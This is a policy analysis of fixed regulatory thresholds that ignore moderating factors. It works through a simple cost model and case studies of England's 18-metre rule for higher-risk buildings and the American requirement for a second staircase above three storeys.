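# Regulatory thresholds that leave out context: evidence from buildings, chemicals, public health and AI

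## What a trigger threshold is, and what goes wrong when it leaves out context

A trigger threshold is a fixed value of a measured quantity above which safeguards or other duties become mandatory. Safety law contains many of them, based on quantities such as the height of a block of flats, the level of radon gas in a home or the amount of computation used to train an AI model. These thresholds are easy to state and usually easy to check. But the danger they address tends to depend on several factors, and a threshold based on one factor stays the same when the others change.

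Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses a speed limit of 65 miles per hour as his example of a legal rule, by which he means a fixed legal result that follows from one or more "triggering facts". Under this rule, whether a driver has broken the law depends only on whether they went faster than 65.

Lawmakers want fewer and milder crashes, but they regulate speed because a roadside officer can measure it and can't measure the chance of a crash. Speed is a proxy, the quantity a rule measures in place of the risk that lawmakers want to reduce. Ice, fog, worn tyres and heavy traffic are moderators, factors that raise or lower the risk at a given value of the proxy. Someone doing 70 on a dry, empty road at noon is probably a false alarm, a case the rule catches although its risk does not justify the safeguard. Someone doing 60 on black ice is a miss, a case the rule leaves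 out although its risk does justify the safeguard. Lawyers call these errors over-inclusion and under-inclusion.

Two common ways to bring context back in are conditional thresholds and first filters. A conditional threshold changes with one or more moderators, as when a speed limit drops in the rain. A first filter is a threshold that only selects cases for closer examination and does not settle which safeguards apply. A roadside camera would work this way if it only passed fast cars on to an officer, who considered the weather and traffic before deciding anything. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on proposals for AI regulation in California, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) recommend using computing power this way. They call it "an excellent initial filter" and would follow it with tests of what a model can do.

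### Two faults that look alike

A threshold can fail for two different reasons, which critics often confuse. Sometimes the proxy measures the hazard badly, and sometimes it measures the hazard well but the rule leaves out the factors that turn the hazard into harm.

The age limit for airline pilots is a clear example of a threshold based on a poor measure. In 1959 the US Federal Aviation Administration barred anyone aged 60 or over from piloting an airliner. Diver's 1983 article *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* uses this rule as its running example. The agency was worried about the decline of certain physical and mental functions, but age tracks that decline only loosely, and the agency conceded that its data did not point to 60 or any other particular age. The rule therefore grounded many pilots who could have kept flying safely, and it may have let some continue who should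 have stopped earlier. The natural remedy is a better measure, and Congress ordered a study of the rule's medical basis to look for one. The study panel reviewed a wide range of medical and performance tests and found none that predicted loss of function well enough to replace age.

Thresholds for water pollution fail in a different way. Diver notes that the same quantity of a pollutant can do very different amounts of harm in different streams. Measuring the discharge more precisely would not solve this problem, because the rule includes no information about the stream.

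One way to tell the faults apart is to imagine measuring the hazard itself perfectly, such as the pilot's true chance of collapsing at the controls or the exact mass of pollutant. If the errors would then disappear, the proxy was the problem, but if they would persist, the rule is missing a moderator. For example, no medical test of the first pilot would show whether a second pilot could take over, which would make a collapse far less deadly but no less likely. Many rules have both faults.

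Measuring the proxy more precisely is worth the money in the first situation but a waste of it in the second, where the regulator needs another variable and a way to find its value at each site.

Neither fault has much to do with the common complaint that thresholds are arbitrary. Arnold and Bernardo grant that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is somewhat arbitrary, but reply that governments set such limits all the time because they have to stop somewhere. That seems right, since moving a threshold by one unit changes the treatment of only the few cases next to it. But a missing moderator produces errors far from the threshold, as simple arithmetic shows.

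### A simple model

Suppose the expected harm at a site is x·m, where x is the proxy and m is the moderator. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a safeguard costs c and removes the harm completely. The safeguard is worth its cost when x·m is at least c, or equivalently when x is at least c/m. The threshold should therefore be c/m, which halves when m doubles, so a fixed threshold can be right for only one value of m.

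Bad measurement is a separate problem from a missing m, and solving one does not help with the other. When the regulator sees only a noisy proxy for x, even a threshold set at exactly c/m will misclassify some sites.

Some real moderators add a fixed amount of risk instead of multiplying it, and others eliminate the hazard. The cost c can also vary. Diver points out that preventing pollution is more expensive in some industries than in others. A single threshold on x will still be wrong for somebody whenever the right threshold depends on something besides x.

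An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are 1,000 sites and a safeguard that costs 10 at each. m is 1 at 800 ordinary sites and 4 at the other 200, and x is spread evenly from 0 to 20 in both groups. The right threshold for x is then 10 at the ordinary sites and 2.5 at the high-m sites.

Suppose the regulator sets a single threshold at 10. All the ordinary sites are treated correctly, but high-m sites with x between 2.5 and 10 are missed, although the expected harm at each is greater than the cost of the safeguard. These are 7.5/20 of the 200 high-m sites, so there are 75 misses and no false alarms. If the regulator lowers the threshold to 2.5, there are no misses, but 7.5/20 of the 800 ordinary sites, or 300, have to pay for a safeguard that isn't worth having. Separate thresholds of 10 for ordinary sites and 2.5 for high-m sites avoid both errors.

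Counting errors gives small and large ones equal weight, so it helps to measure the loss from each. The loss from a miss is x·m − c, the harm left unprevented minus the money saved on the safeguard. The loss from a false alarm is c − x·m. In this example, a line at 10 produces misses with an average loss of 15, and a line at 2.5 produces false alarms with an average loss of 3.75. The total loss happens to be the same for both lines, 1,125. A regulator who can see only x should expect harm of 1.6x at a site, because m averages 1.6 across all sites, and should therefore put the line at 10/1.6, or 6.25. That leaves about 38 misses and 150 false alarms and cuts the total loss to roughly 560, the lowest possible with a single line.

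These figures assume that someone knows m. If inspectors misread the moderator at a share p of the sites in each group, using two thresholds produces 300p false alarms and 75p misses. The waste is then 2,250p, which is less than that of the best single threshold when p is below a quarter.

That margin for error is generous, but it assumes that sites don't misreport m on purpose. A high-m site with x at 8 avoids the 10 by reporting itself as low-m, while a low-m site gains nothing by claiming to be high-m. If every high-m site reports itself as low-m, the 75 misses return and the waste goes back up to 1,125, twice the waste under the compromise line.

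| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line at 10 | 75 | 0 | 1,125 |
| One line at 2.5 | 0 | 300 | 1,125 |
| One line at 6.25 | about 38 | 150 | about 560 |
| Two lines, m known | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two lines, m misread at a share p of sites | 75p | 300p | 2,250p |
| Two lines, every high-m site reports itself as low-m | 75 | 0 | 1,125 |

So the regulator needs some way to check, which costs money. It can limit that cost by inspecting only the 375 sites between 2.5 and 10, because no site below 2.5 needs the safeguard and every site above 10 does, whatever its moderator. Compared with the compromise line, accurate inspection saves more than it costs if a visit costs less than 1.5, or 15% of the price of the safeguard. If the two values of m were closer together, or fewer sites had the high value, inspection would save less, and at some point the compromise line would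 be the sensible choice.

### Why lawmakers still choose single lines

The most obvious alternative to a threshold is what lawyers call a standard, which names a goal and leaves a court or an agency to decide afterwards whether somebody's conduct met it. Parchomovsky and Stein (2015), in *Catalogs*, give the example of Montana, which in the 1990s required daytime drivers only to be "reasonable and prudent". A threshold is a rule, which settles the answer beforehand. Kennedy traces the contrast between rules and standards to the nineteenth-century jurist Ihering, whose main example of a mechanical rule was legal capacity that depends on age alone.

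Diver drafts the pilot rule in three ways. The first version retires everyone at 60. The second bars any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses tables that list every disqualifying combination of age, experience, hours flown, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors. He then judges each version by whether its words have a settled meaning, whether people can apply it without great effort, and whether its results fit the purpose. The age limit does very well on the first two tests and badly on the third. "Unreasonable risk" sounds faithful to the purpose but means different things to different readers. The tables may sort pilots quite accurately, but they are laborious to use.

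Those tables set a conditional threshold, which is still a rule. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) separates two questions that earlier writers tended to merge: how finely a law distinguishes between cases, and whether it gets its content before or after people act. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) observes that many safety regulations are far more detailed and sensitive to context than anything a jury would come up with if asked simply what was appropriate. Korobkin agrees that an exception makes a rule more complex without turning it into a standard, provided that people can still work out in advance how it applies to them. Much of the praise for bright lines is an argument against standards, so it does not automatically count against having two lines instead of one.

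The economic version of the debate goes back to Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). Diver, building loosely on their scheme, sorts the consequences of a rule's wording into four categories: how many people comply, how many cases the rule puts on the wrong side, what it costs to write the rule and what it costs to apply it. False alarms and misses belong only to the second category. A lawmaker can therefore know that a threshold is crude and still prefer it, if the gains in the other three are large enough.

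Predictability is the benefit people mention first. Someone who knows the speed limit knows before setting out what the law requires. Korobkin adds that certainty keeps disputes out of court, because two sides who expect the same verdict have little reason to pay for a trial. A conditional threshold loses little predictability, at least for people who know their own circumstances, and may lose less than its length suggests. Kaplow describes a complicated set of rules about which roads lorries with hazardous cargo may use. Drivers who never carry such cargo ignore the rules and the few who carry it every week learn them, so the rules achieve most of their benefit even though hardly anybody has read them.

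Cheap enforcement is a stronger argument for a single line, because every moderator added to a rule is one more fact that somebody has to establish. Korobkin explains that the cost of designing a rule falls mostly at the start and is then spread over every later case, which favours rules where the same question comes up thousands of times. Of the four agencies Diver studied, the one with the heaviest caseload had the clearest penalty rules. By his account, between 500 and 1,000 airline pilots were turning 60 each year in the early 1980s. Losing a career is serious enough to warrant a hearing, so a vaguer test than an age limit of 60 could have meant hundreds of hearings a year. Kaplow's analysis also supports a simpler rule when the people subject to it know the relevant facts but the government can learn them only at great expense. With a more detailed rule, the authorities might then pay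 to establish those facts in case after case without changing many people's behaviour.

One way round this is to let people report their own circumstances. Kaplow thinks self-reporting tends to be efficient when individuals can find out the facts much more cheaply than the state can. But he sees a drawback in combining it with finer rules, because some people will gather information only to decide what to report, without changing how they behave. In the invented example, the owners of high-m sites who pass as ordinary do this.

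The remaining argument concerns discretion, the freedom of officials to decide cases as they see fit. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) gives this argument more weight than predictability, a virtue he considers often overstated. He describes rules as generalisations that officials must follow even where the generalisation fails. A minimum driving age of sixteen rests on a rough link between age and responsibility, but some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some adults drive terribly. An official who could set the age aside whenever it gave a silly result would correct some of those errors, but would also misjudge some cases that the rule had got right. Schauer asks which set of mistakes is worse, given how often each occurs and how much damage it does. He does not think the answer always favours the rule, and he has some sympathy with the view that people exaggerate how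 often officials get things wrong.

He cares about who holds power, apart from accuracy. An officer with authority to ticket anyone driving above 55 miles per hour decides how fast a car was going, but not what speed is too fast or who deserves to be let off. An officer told to "ensure safe driving" decides those things too. A conditional threshold is much closer to the speed limit, because officials have to check the moderator but don't have to weigh it. How much discretion they have depends on what the moderator is. An inspector can see whether a building has sprinklers, but would have to judge whether a company's safety culture is sound.

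Exemptions are the usual compromise, but they work better when a rule covers too much than when it covers too little. Schauer uses the example of a restaurant with a sign reading "No dogs allowed". Letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest liberty for the staff to take, while stretching the sign to cover bears and pigs looks like making up a new rule, even though a bear would be worse to have in a restaurant than a dog. He warns that this contrast rests on a particular view of when official power is dangerous, but it matters in practice for trigger thresholds. An agency can fairly easily excuse a site that the threshold has caught by mistake, but it will have much more trouble imposing duties on a site that the text leaves out. A low threshold with a working exemption procedure can therefore limit both errors, while a high threshold will still miss sites it should cover, however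 generous its exemptions.

An exemption procedure has to work in practice. Congress had given the aviation agency power to exempt individuals in the public interest, and several pilots applied. According to Diver, the agency refused every petition without a hearing, and the courts upheld it each time. To grant some petitions, the agency would have needed a way to choose among them, and Diver doubts that a good one exists. A standard such as "reasonably healthy" is vague, while a requirement to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is precise but has little to do with flying. A better test would need the tables again. An agency that considers every petition seriously may also spend much of what the simple rule had saved.

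Thresholds can also become outdated. Korobkin notes that a fixed rule suits a settled field better than one where the right answer changes from year to year, such as when a safety device becomes cheap enough to be worth fitting. Arnold and Bernardo expect any AI threshold to become outdated, and warn that a law with no means of updating it may soon cover the wrong systems. In the model, m or c can change while x and the threshold stay the same.

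The arithmetic closely fits Kaplow's general condition for more detailed rules, that harm varies a great deal between cases and the information needed to tell them apart is easy to get. The pilot rule did not meet the second part of that condition. Diver acknowledged in 1983 that the rule retired experienced people whose replacements cost an estimated $250,000 each to train. He still favoured keeping the age limit, because the available tests would have let some pilots with undetectable risks go on flying, and the balance was so uncertain that even a modest procedural saving was enough to decide it. His conclusion concerns a rule whose main problem was a poor proxy with no better one available. It applies less readily to a rule that leaves out something an inspector could easily see.

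### The choice of cases

Six rules from engineering and public health let us compare the model with experience. Each leaves out a different kind of moderator, and each has data showing who was misclassified or what happened after regulators changed the threshold. England's height threshold for residential buildings does not account for a building's materials or its residents. American rules on second staircases depend on the number of storeys, and for a long time gave little weight to sprinklers. Lists of dangerous chemicals leave out much about the conditions in which a plant handles them. The same radon level applies to smokers and non-smokers. The same workplace temperature trigger applies to newcomers and to people whose bodies have adjusted to the heat. The same COVID-19 case rate applies to populations with very different levels of immunity.

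This report examines rules chosen because each leaves something out, so they can't show how common that fault is in safety law. We can still use them to see how large the resulting errors become and whether anyone managed to measure the missing factor at a reasonable cost. The same two questions apply to AI thresholds, which have a much shorter record.

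## England's 18-metre line for higher-risk buildings

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a residential high-rise in west London, spread to the exterior cladding and killed 72 people. Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022, which created stricter controls for "higher-risk buildings". These are either at least 18 metres high or at least seven storeys, and contain at least two homes. Despite the name, the definition leaves out cladding, sprinklers, alarms and how easily the residents could get out.

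MHCLG's *Definition of higher-risk buildings* (2025), a policy paper from the housing ministry, describes the duties that begin at this line. A new national body, the Building Safety Regulator, must approve the plans before building work starts, a stage called Gateway 2. It must also approve major changes during the work and certify a new building before anyone moves in. Once people live there, the owners or managers must register the building, assess its safety risks, take all reasonable steps to control them and write a safety case report. They also need a system for reporting incidents and a strategy for involving residents in safety decisions. The regulator examines all this when it calls the building in for a building assessment certificate.

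A six-storey block of 17.9 metres stays under the older system, in which a local council or a private firm checks the work. Its managers still have to assess fire risk, because a separate law requires that at any height. But the block stays outside the regulator's remit, and this has spared builders long delays. According to the law firm CMS's *BSA Annual Review 2026* (2026), Gateway 2 approval took nine months on average between October 2023 and March 2025, although the rules allowed for 12 weeks. By February 2026 the wait for new schemes was down to about 13 weeks.

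### From ten storeys to 18 metres

The first proposed threshold was higher than 18 metres. Dame Judith Hackitt, who led the government's independent review of building regulations after Grenfell, recommended covering residential buildings of ten storeys or more. Fire statistics at the time suggested that these buildings had fires at more than twice the rate of lower buildings, and about three times as many deaths per 1,000 fires. The industry was also familiar with the idea, because official building guidance already sorted buildings by height and use.

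During consultation, many respondents said that a ten-storey threshold would leave out too many mid-rise blocks. The Home Office also produced new figures on fires per building, which seemed to show that the danger rose at heights well below ten storeys. The government settled on 18 metres. Its expert advisers, including Hackitt, said that in most blocks below that height, cheaper measures such as alarms, sprinklers and smoke control could deal with any fire risks that were identified. That is a reasonable argument for regulating lower blocks more lightly, but it assumes that someone identifies the risks and installs the measures.

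The seven-storey test came later, after respondents warned that developers would game a threshold based only on height. A developer could keep a seven-storey block just under 18 metres by making each storey slightly lower, which would not reduce the number of people inside or help them get out. The storey test is harder to evade because a developer would have to hide a whole storey. Most respondents also wanted the regime to cover more buildings from the start, but they couldn't agree on any factor besides height for choosing them.

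A building's use plays a small part in whether it counts as higher-risk. Hospitals and care homes that reach the 18-metre line count as higher-risk during design, construction and alteration, but not during ordinary occupation, when other laws and inspectors cover them. The regime excludes hotels, prisons and barracks entirely.

### The Inquiry's objection and the regulator's reply

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry published its final report in September 2024. In recommendation 113.7, the Inquiry criticised the definition of a higher-risk building for relying on height alone, which it called "essentially arbitrary in nature". It thought a building's use mattered more, especially the likely presence of vulnerable people who would struggle to evacuate, and asked for an urgent review of the definition.

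The more serious part of this complaint is that the rule leaves out residents' mobility, which affects how dangerous a given height is. Someone who can't use the stairs may be in more danger on the fifth floor of a 16-metre block than a healthy person on the eighth floor of a taller one.

The regulator completed its review in February 2025, recommending no change, and the ministry published it that December. Its main argument is that two people looking at the same building should reach the same conclusion about whether the regime applies. Builders need to know which rules they are working under, and the regulator needs to know which buildings it is responsible for. Height and use pass this test. The regulator considers vulnerability subjective and lists how it varies. It ranges from walking slowly to complete immobility, and may be lifelong or last as long as a pregnancy or an injury. Some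 of it is invisible, such as chronic pain or poor memory, and some depends on the surroundings, as when a resident cannot understand emergency instructions in English. The regulator doubts that any definition could cover all this, even with a matrix of risk factors.

Its second argument is that the regime would have to cover many more buildings. Lowering the line to 11 metres for residential blocks would add between 71,000 and 79,000, roughly a sevenfold increase, which implies that the regime now covers about 12,000 or 13,000. The specialists who assess applications are scarce, and more money would not necessarily produce more of them. It already took five to six weeks on average to bring a team together for a first meeting. Residents would also bear some of the cost, which the regulator thought unfair where the evidence didn't show a higher risk.

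The regulator also noted that the regime had been fully running only since April 2024 and that industry was struggling with it. By August 2025, 40% of applications for building approval had been found invalid before assessment began, often because they lacked basic information. Members of the regulator's advisory committee wanted the system to settle before anyone expanded it. At the ministry's round tables, people in the industry said they would prefer a more nuanced test than height, but they gave the same warning about timing. The regulator also rejected a narrower scope, because it believed the regime was stopping unsafe work and that another transition would be disruptive.

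Finally, it argued that other rules already protect vulnerable people. New blocks of flats 11 metres or taller and new care homes of any height must have sprinklers. The government was also introducing personal evacuation plans for residents who need help to get out.

The argument from objectivity is convincing against basing a building's status on who actually lives there. A block could become higher-risk when one tenant broke a leg and stop being so when another moved out, and a developer applying for approval has no tenants to assess. But the Inquiry wrote of a building's use and the *likely* presence of vulnerable people, and an official can usually establish use from a planning document. The ministry accepts this in principle. Jugdoyal (2025), in *Letter on government response to definition of higher-risk buildings review*, told councils and fire chiefs that the regime had relied on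 "building use as a proxy for vulnerability". However, the regime relies on use only above the line, so a three-storey care home is excluded however frail its residents are.

The other protections on the regulator's list also show that a conditional threshold can be objective. The sprinkler requirement starts at 11 metres for flats and at ground level for care homes. Personal evacuation plans will apply in every higher-risk building, and also in blocks of 11 to 18 metres where everyone is meant to leave at once in a fire. Two people could apply either rule and reach the same answer, and the same would be true of a rule that set a lower height for retirement housing, for example.

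People can also dispute a building's height or number of storeys. Designing Buildings' *Definition of higher-risk buildings* describes a July 2024 tribunal case that depended on how to classify a roof garden. MHCLG's *Criteria for being a higher-risk building during the occupation phase* says the law needs clarifying as a result. This is a minor problem for the two-observers test, because an amendment can settle what counts as a storey, though none could settle who counts as vulnerable.

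The regulator has better evidence on hospitals. Between April 2010 and March 2025 there were 0.82 deaths per 1,000 fires in hospitals and other buildings providing medical care, well below the rate in flats of any height. Patients are often much less able to escape than people at home, so staff, alarms and regular inspection are presumably making up for it. That supports leaving hospitals to their existing regulators, but we can't infer much from it about the risk to a frail person living alone in an ordinary flat, where there are no staff.

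The figure of 71,000 to 79,000 buildings is a strong argument against a general line at 11 metres. In the simple model the safeguard cost the same at every site, but here the cost would rise as the regime grew, because each extra building would need time from the same few specialists. They might have less time for a thirty-storey block because they were working on a six-storey one. However, the Inquiry had not asked for a line at 11 metres. Adding only buildings with certain uses, or only blocks with combustible walls, would bring in far fewer buildings, and the review contains no estimate for such an extension.

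### What the fire statistics can support

The review also defends height as a measure of danger with these figures for flats. The last column compares the average number of fires a year from April 2017 to March 2025 with the average for the previous seven years.

| Storeys | Deaths per 1,000 fires, 2010–2025 | Change in yearly fires |
|---|---|---|
| One to three | 5.7 | down 13.5% |
| Four to nine | 4.3 | down 3.8% |
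| Ten or more | 10.8 | down 12.3% |

From these, MHCLG concludes that height still correlates directly with the risk of death, but that is true only of the top band. Fires in flats of four to nine storeys were less deadly than those in flats of one to three, and the legal line, at seven storeys, falls inside that middle band. The published statistics don't separate four to six storeys from seven to nine, and the regulator acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell whether including the seven-to-nine group is right. It also accepts that there is evidence for considering a line at ten storeys, Hackitt's original proposal.

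The rate for the tallest flats also includes the 72 deaths at Grenfell. The review doesn't give the number of fires behind the rates, so readers can't calculate from it what the rate would be without Grenfell. But if there were N fires in the tallest flats over the fifteen years, excluding those deaths would lower the rate by 72,000/N. If N were about 14,100, or 940 fires a year, the rate would fall from 10.8 to 5.7, the same as in the lowest flats. With fewer fires, it would fall further.

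An assessment of the regime should take Grenfell into account, because the regime was designed to prevent another such fire. Disasters that kill dozens of people are rare, and fifteen years is too short a period to estimate how often they happen. The ministry can reasonably treat Grenfell as evidence of how bad a fire in a tall building can be. But a single fire can't show the height at which the danger starts to rise, which anyone setting a height threshold needs to know.

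The Home Office figures that helped to bring the line down to 18 metres measure how often fires start, rather than how many deaths occur per 1,000 fires. They show 43 fires per 1,000 apartment blocks between 18 and 30 metres and 366 per 1,000 at 30 metres and above, compared with 9 per 1,000 for blocks of all heights. Some of this rise, perhaps most of it, must come from taller buildings having more flats, because the figures count fires per building. If every flat in the country had the same chance of a fire, a tower with 120 flats would have 30 times as many fires as a converted house with four.

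The number of flats matters for safety because more people are at risk when a fire spreads beyond the flat where it started. It is sensible to regulate the number of flats, but that is a different quantity from height, and an inspector can count it directly. To place the line properly, the government would need to know how many deaths to expect in a building at each number of storeys, and how many of them the new duties would prevent. Neither existing set of figures comes close to showing this. They give some support to stricter rules for the tallest towers, but hardly any to choosing 18 metres over 15 or 25.

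### The Cube and other fires near the line

On the evening of 15 November 2019, a fire probably started by a discarded cigarette broke out at The Cube, a student residence in Bolton with 217 residents. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *The Cube Incident Report and Key Observations* describes two blocks, a converted office building that counted as high-rise and a purpose-built seven-storey block where crews first encountered the fire. The service had recorded the second block as under 18 metres and therefore not high-rise.

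Both blocks were clad in high-pressure laminate, which is made of wood-based layers soaked in resin and pressed together at high temperature. Neither had sprinklers. When the first commander arrived at 20:34, he could see no smoke or flames from outside. Twenty minutes later he reported that all six floors were on fire. (The service's plan of the building shows a ground floor and six more above it.) Firefighters rescued two people through windows, one of them from a sixth-floor flat that the fire destroyed soon afterwards. Nobody died or was seriously injured.

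Height had affected what the builders could put on the walls. The firm that inspected the building work told Northern Quota, a local news site, that the cladding had met the fire rules "for a building of this height". Construction Management reported that within days there were calls for the ban on combustible materials to depend on risk instead of height alone.

A threshold based on 18 metres therefore missed the Cube. The Act would probably cover it, because its seven storeys are now enough to qualify. The fire is a better argument for the storey test that Parliament added than against height thresholds, although campaigners often cite it against them.

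The same fire service report mentions two blocks that are closer to being misses. In 2015 a barbecue on a top-floor balcony in Wigan set fire to a six-storey timber-framed building. People from 120 flats had to leave, and 50 flats needed extensive repair or rebuilding. In June 2019 a fire spread along timber balconies on a new six-storey block in Barking, east London, and destroyed 20 flats. Assuming both blocks were under 18 metres, as six-storey blocks usually are, the Act would leave them out today. The fire service concluded from these and similar fires that the risks of poor construction are "not solely dependent on height". The two fires show that a low building can burn very badly, but the report records no deaths in either, and the regime is meant to prevent fires that kill many people. They are therefore weaker evidence of a miss than a fatal fire in a low building would be.

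The Cube's fire may have turned out much better because of who lived there. Its residents were mostly students, and the building had an alarm and a policy of evacuating everyone at once, although some residents ignored the alarm because it went off so often. Residents of most blocks of flats are told to stay put unless the fire reaches them. A fire in a retirement community with the same walls and the same seven storeys could have been much worse. This is speculation, but the Inquiry had that situation in mind, and the definition of a higher-risk building does not take account of who lives there.

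### What changed in 2026

In 2026 the government kept the 18-metre line but changed the rules for buildings above it. The first problem was that minor jobs could require a full application. Work on an existing higher-risk building falls into Category A, which requires a full set of documents, or Category B, which requires less. Even a small job can fall into Category A if it affects fire protection or the internal layout. MHCLG's *Improving proportionality and building safety outcomes in building control* (2026) gives the example of someone who has to submit a full application to replace one fire door inside their own flat. By February 2026 the regulator had received 1,944 Category A applications, excluding work to replace cladding, about five times as many as it had expected.

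The ministry proposed moving most work inside a single flat to Category B. Jobs that could endanger the rest of the building, such as altering a load-bearing wall or the door to a shared corridor, would stay in Category A. The ministry estimated that the change would save the applicant and the regulator about seven hours each per application, worth £2.4 million to £3.1 million in total over ten years. That is a small sum nationally, but the time would matter to someone waiting to fit a kitchen. Gaming was again a risk, because a landlord could split a large project into many small applications. The regulator would be able to demand the full documents if it suspected this.

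In July the government said it was "minded to" go ahead with the change for individual flats and would keep considering a similar one for small jobs in shared areas, according to the law firm BCLP's *Building Safety* (2026). From 1 September it also let telecoms companies drill holes for fibre-optic cables without prior approval. A further consultation on urgent repairs closed on 3 September. The existing exemption covers repairs but often not replacements. Mondaq's *Government moves to make higher-risk building safety requirements more proportionate* explains that replacing a failed alarm system could therefore require full approval first, which would delay work needed for safety.

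The regulator was also already using more than the 18-metre line to decide which occupied buildings to call in for assessment. Chambers and Partners' *A year of transition for the Building Safety Regulator* lists buildings over 30 metres with at least 11 homes, buildings of 18 to 30 metres with more than 378 homes, and buildings with the type of cladding used on Grenfell. For this purpose, 18 metres is a first filter, followed by a conditional threshold in which the required number of homes depends on the height. Propertymark's *Higher-risk building reforms aim to make safety processes more proportionate* (2026) reports that assessments were taking twice as long as planned and that the regulator had refused 66% of the applications made so far in 2026. The regulator now intends to use more information about risk and to call in new buildings only where necessary. The head of a property managers'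 body, quoted in The Property Institute's *Ministerial announcements on building safety remediation* (2026), supported the principle but warned that it will work only if the underlying risk assessment is robust.

The rules on public funding for replacing dangerous cladding have moved furthest from relying on height. Buildings under 11 metres could not previously apply to the main government fund. In August 2026 it opened to them for eight weeks, provided a specialist appraisal of the outer walls had found a risk to life. The fund now prioritises new applications by that risk rather than by height alone. The minister's statement, reported in Fire Safety Matters' *Government affirms commitment to "effective building safety regime"* (2026), also gives the nearest thing to a count of low buildings that the cut-off wrongly excluded. Officials had investigated every building under 11 metres brought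 to their attention since 2022, and the clear majority did not need their cladding replaced. Since people presumably reported the buildings that worried them, the share of all low buildings that need the work is probably smaller. The old cut-off correctly excluded most of the buildings investigated, but it also excluded a few dangerous ones that could be identified only by inspecting their walls.

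The definition has not changed since the Inquiry criticised it. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists recommendation 113.7 as complete, which is fair on a literal reading, because the Inquiry asked only for a review. The regulator will review the evidence at least once a year. The law firm Burges Salmon expects the five-year review of the Act in 2027 to reopen the question of use and vulnerability, and the regulator hopes to have better data on seven-storey buildings by then.

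## The American rule requiring a second staircase above three storeys

American building codes also set a height threshold, but theirs affects the shape of the building as well as the paperwork. The International Building Code is a model code written by a private non-profit, the International Code Council, and most American states and cities adopt it with their own changes. Until its 2027 edition, it required apartment buildings of more than three storeys to have a second staircase, which usually meant a corridor on every floor to join the two.

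For buildings of up to three storeys, the code does take some context into account. *Minnesota Single-Exit Stairway Apartment Building Study* (Baldassarra, Ozog and colleagues, 2025), a report for the state government, lists the conditions for a single staircase: at most four flats on each storey, no more than 125 feet to the exit, and sprinklers throughout. Above three storeys, these features made no difference. A five-storey block needed a second staircase whether it had two flats on each floor or thirty.

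The rule is meant to prevent fire or smoke from entering a building's only staircase and trapping everyone above. A February 2025 study by two research organisations, Pew Charitable Trusts and the Center for Building in North America, traces it to a fire in Manhattan in 1860. The fire started in a basement bakery and spread up the building's only staircase, which was wooden. The firefighters' ladders could not reach past the fourth floor, and ten people died. New York began requiring a second way out that year, but exempted buildings made of materials that don't burn. The original threshold therefore depended on a building's materials, but most American codes later dropped that condition.

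Other features now reduce the risk of relying on a single staircase. Sprinklers are now compulsory in nearly all new American apartment buildings. Self-closing doors and fire-rated walls, which hold back a fire for a set time, keep smoke out of the staircase. On small floors, fewer people need the stairs and nobody is far from them.

Baldassarra and colleagues analysed how these safeguards combine with an event tree, a diagram that follows a fire through each safeguard working or failing. The number of staircases mattered only if the sprinklers failed to control the fire and the doors to both the burning flat and the stairs on that floor were open. In Minnesota's records for 2004 to 2024, sprinklers controlled about 86% of the fires large enough to set them off. That leaves about one in seven of those fires in which a second staircase could matter, and closed doors reduce that share further.

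### The record in New York and Seattle

The Pew study was the first to count fire deaths in modern American buildings of four to six storeys with one staircase. New York City has allowed small buildings of this kind for decades. Its property records don't list the number of staircases, so the researchers used each building's age, height, floor area and zoning to infer which had only one, and arrived at 4,440 buildings. They then searched fire records and news reports for fatal home fires between November 2012 and March 2024 and matched the addresses to those buildings.

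They found three deaths in 617,801 occupant-years (an occupant-year is one person living in a building for one year), or 4.9 per million. All other homes in the city had 465 deaths in about 102.5 million occupant-years, or 4.5 per million. They found one death in Seattle, which also allows six storeys, but couldn't calculate a rate because nobody knows how many such buildings the city has.

The researchers concluded that a second staircase would not have prevented any of the four deaths. A 73-year-old woman died in a first-floor flat in Manhattan. A couple aged 75 and 81 died on the top floor of a building in Queens that someone had illegally divided into extra flats. The illegal flats had no smoke detectors, and there was a propane tank in the stairwell. A 79-year-old woman in Seattle died after a fire that stayed in her living room, in a building that may count as only three storeys. The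 conclusion seems reasonable, though the researchers had only news reports about the Manhattan death.

The equal death rates are weak evidence of equal risk, because so few people died. The 4,440 buildings had three deaths, and would have had 2.8 at the rate for other homes. If their true risk had been twice that of other homes, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance of three deaths or fewer. The 95% range for their death rate runs from roughly a fifth of the rate for other homes to three times that rate. These calculations treat each death as a separate event, but two of the three victims died in the same fire, so the real uncertainty is greater.

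The absence of any death involving the staircase is more useful evidence, because it directly concerns the danger the rule addresses. But if having one staircase raised the death rate by half, because smoke sometimes trapped people upstairs, there would still be a one-in-four chance of seeing no such death in this record. A blocked staircase also tends to trap several people at once. If each such fire killed five people, then even if having one staircase doubled the death rate, these buildings would more likely than not have had no such fire over the whole period.

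The comparison group is a bigger problem, because "all other residential" buildings in New York include a great many old ones without sprinklers. *Building for Safety* (Rodnyansky, 2025), a later presentation of Pew's research, gives fire death rates by age of building for 2023. Across the US, there were 1.2 deaths per million residents in apartments built since 2000 and 7.7 in older ones. In New York State, the rates were 2.3 and 7.4.

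The single-stair buildings' death rate of 4.9 is about twice the state's rate for new apartments. This doesn't prove they are more dangerous, because three or more deaths would occur by chance about one time in six at the lower rate. The single-stair group may also include some buildings without sprinklers, because it goes back to 1968 and New York required them only from 1999. But the study compares these buildings with the average New York home, which is an easier test than comparing them with similar new buildings that have two staircases. The data are not enough to support its claim that they perform at least as well as "their two-stairway counterparts".

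*States weigh housing cost cuts against fire safety concerns* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Pew has lobbied and testified for the change. Pew's study opens with the housing shortage. The average home may still be the right comparison for a housing policy if the people who would move into these blocks now live in older and more dangerous buildings. That depends on how many blocks developers would build.

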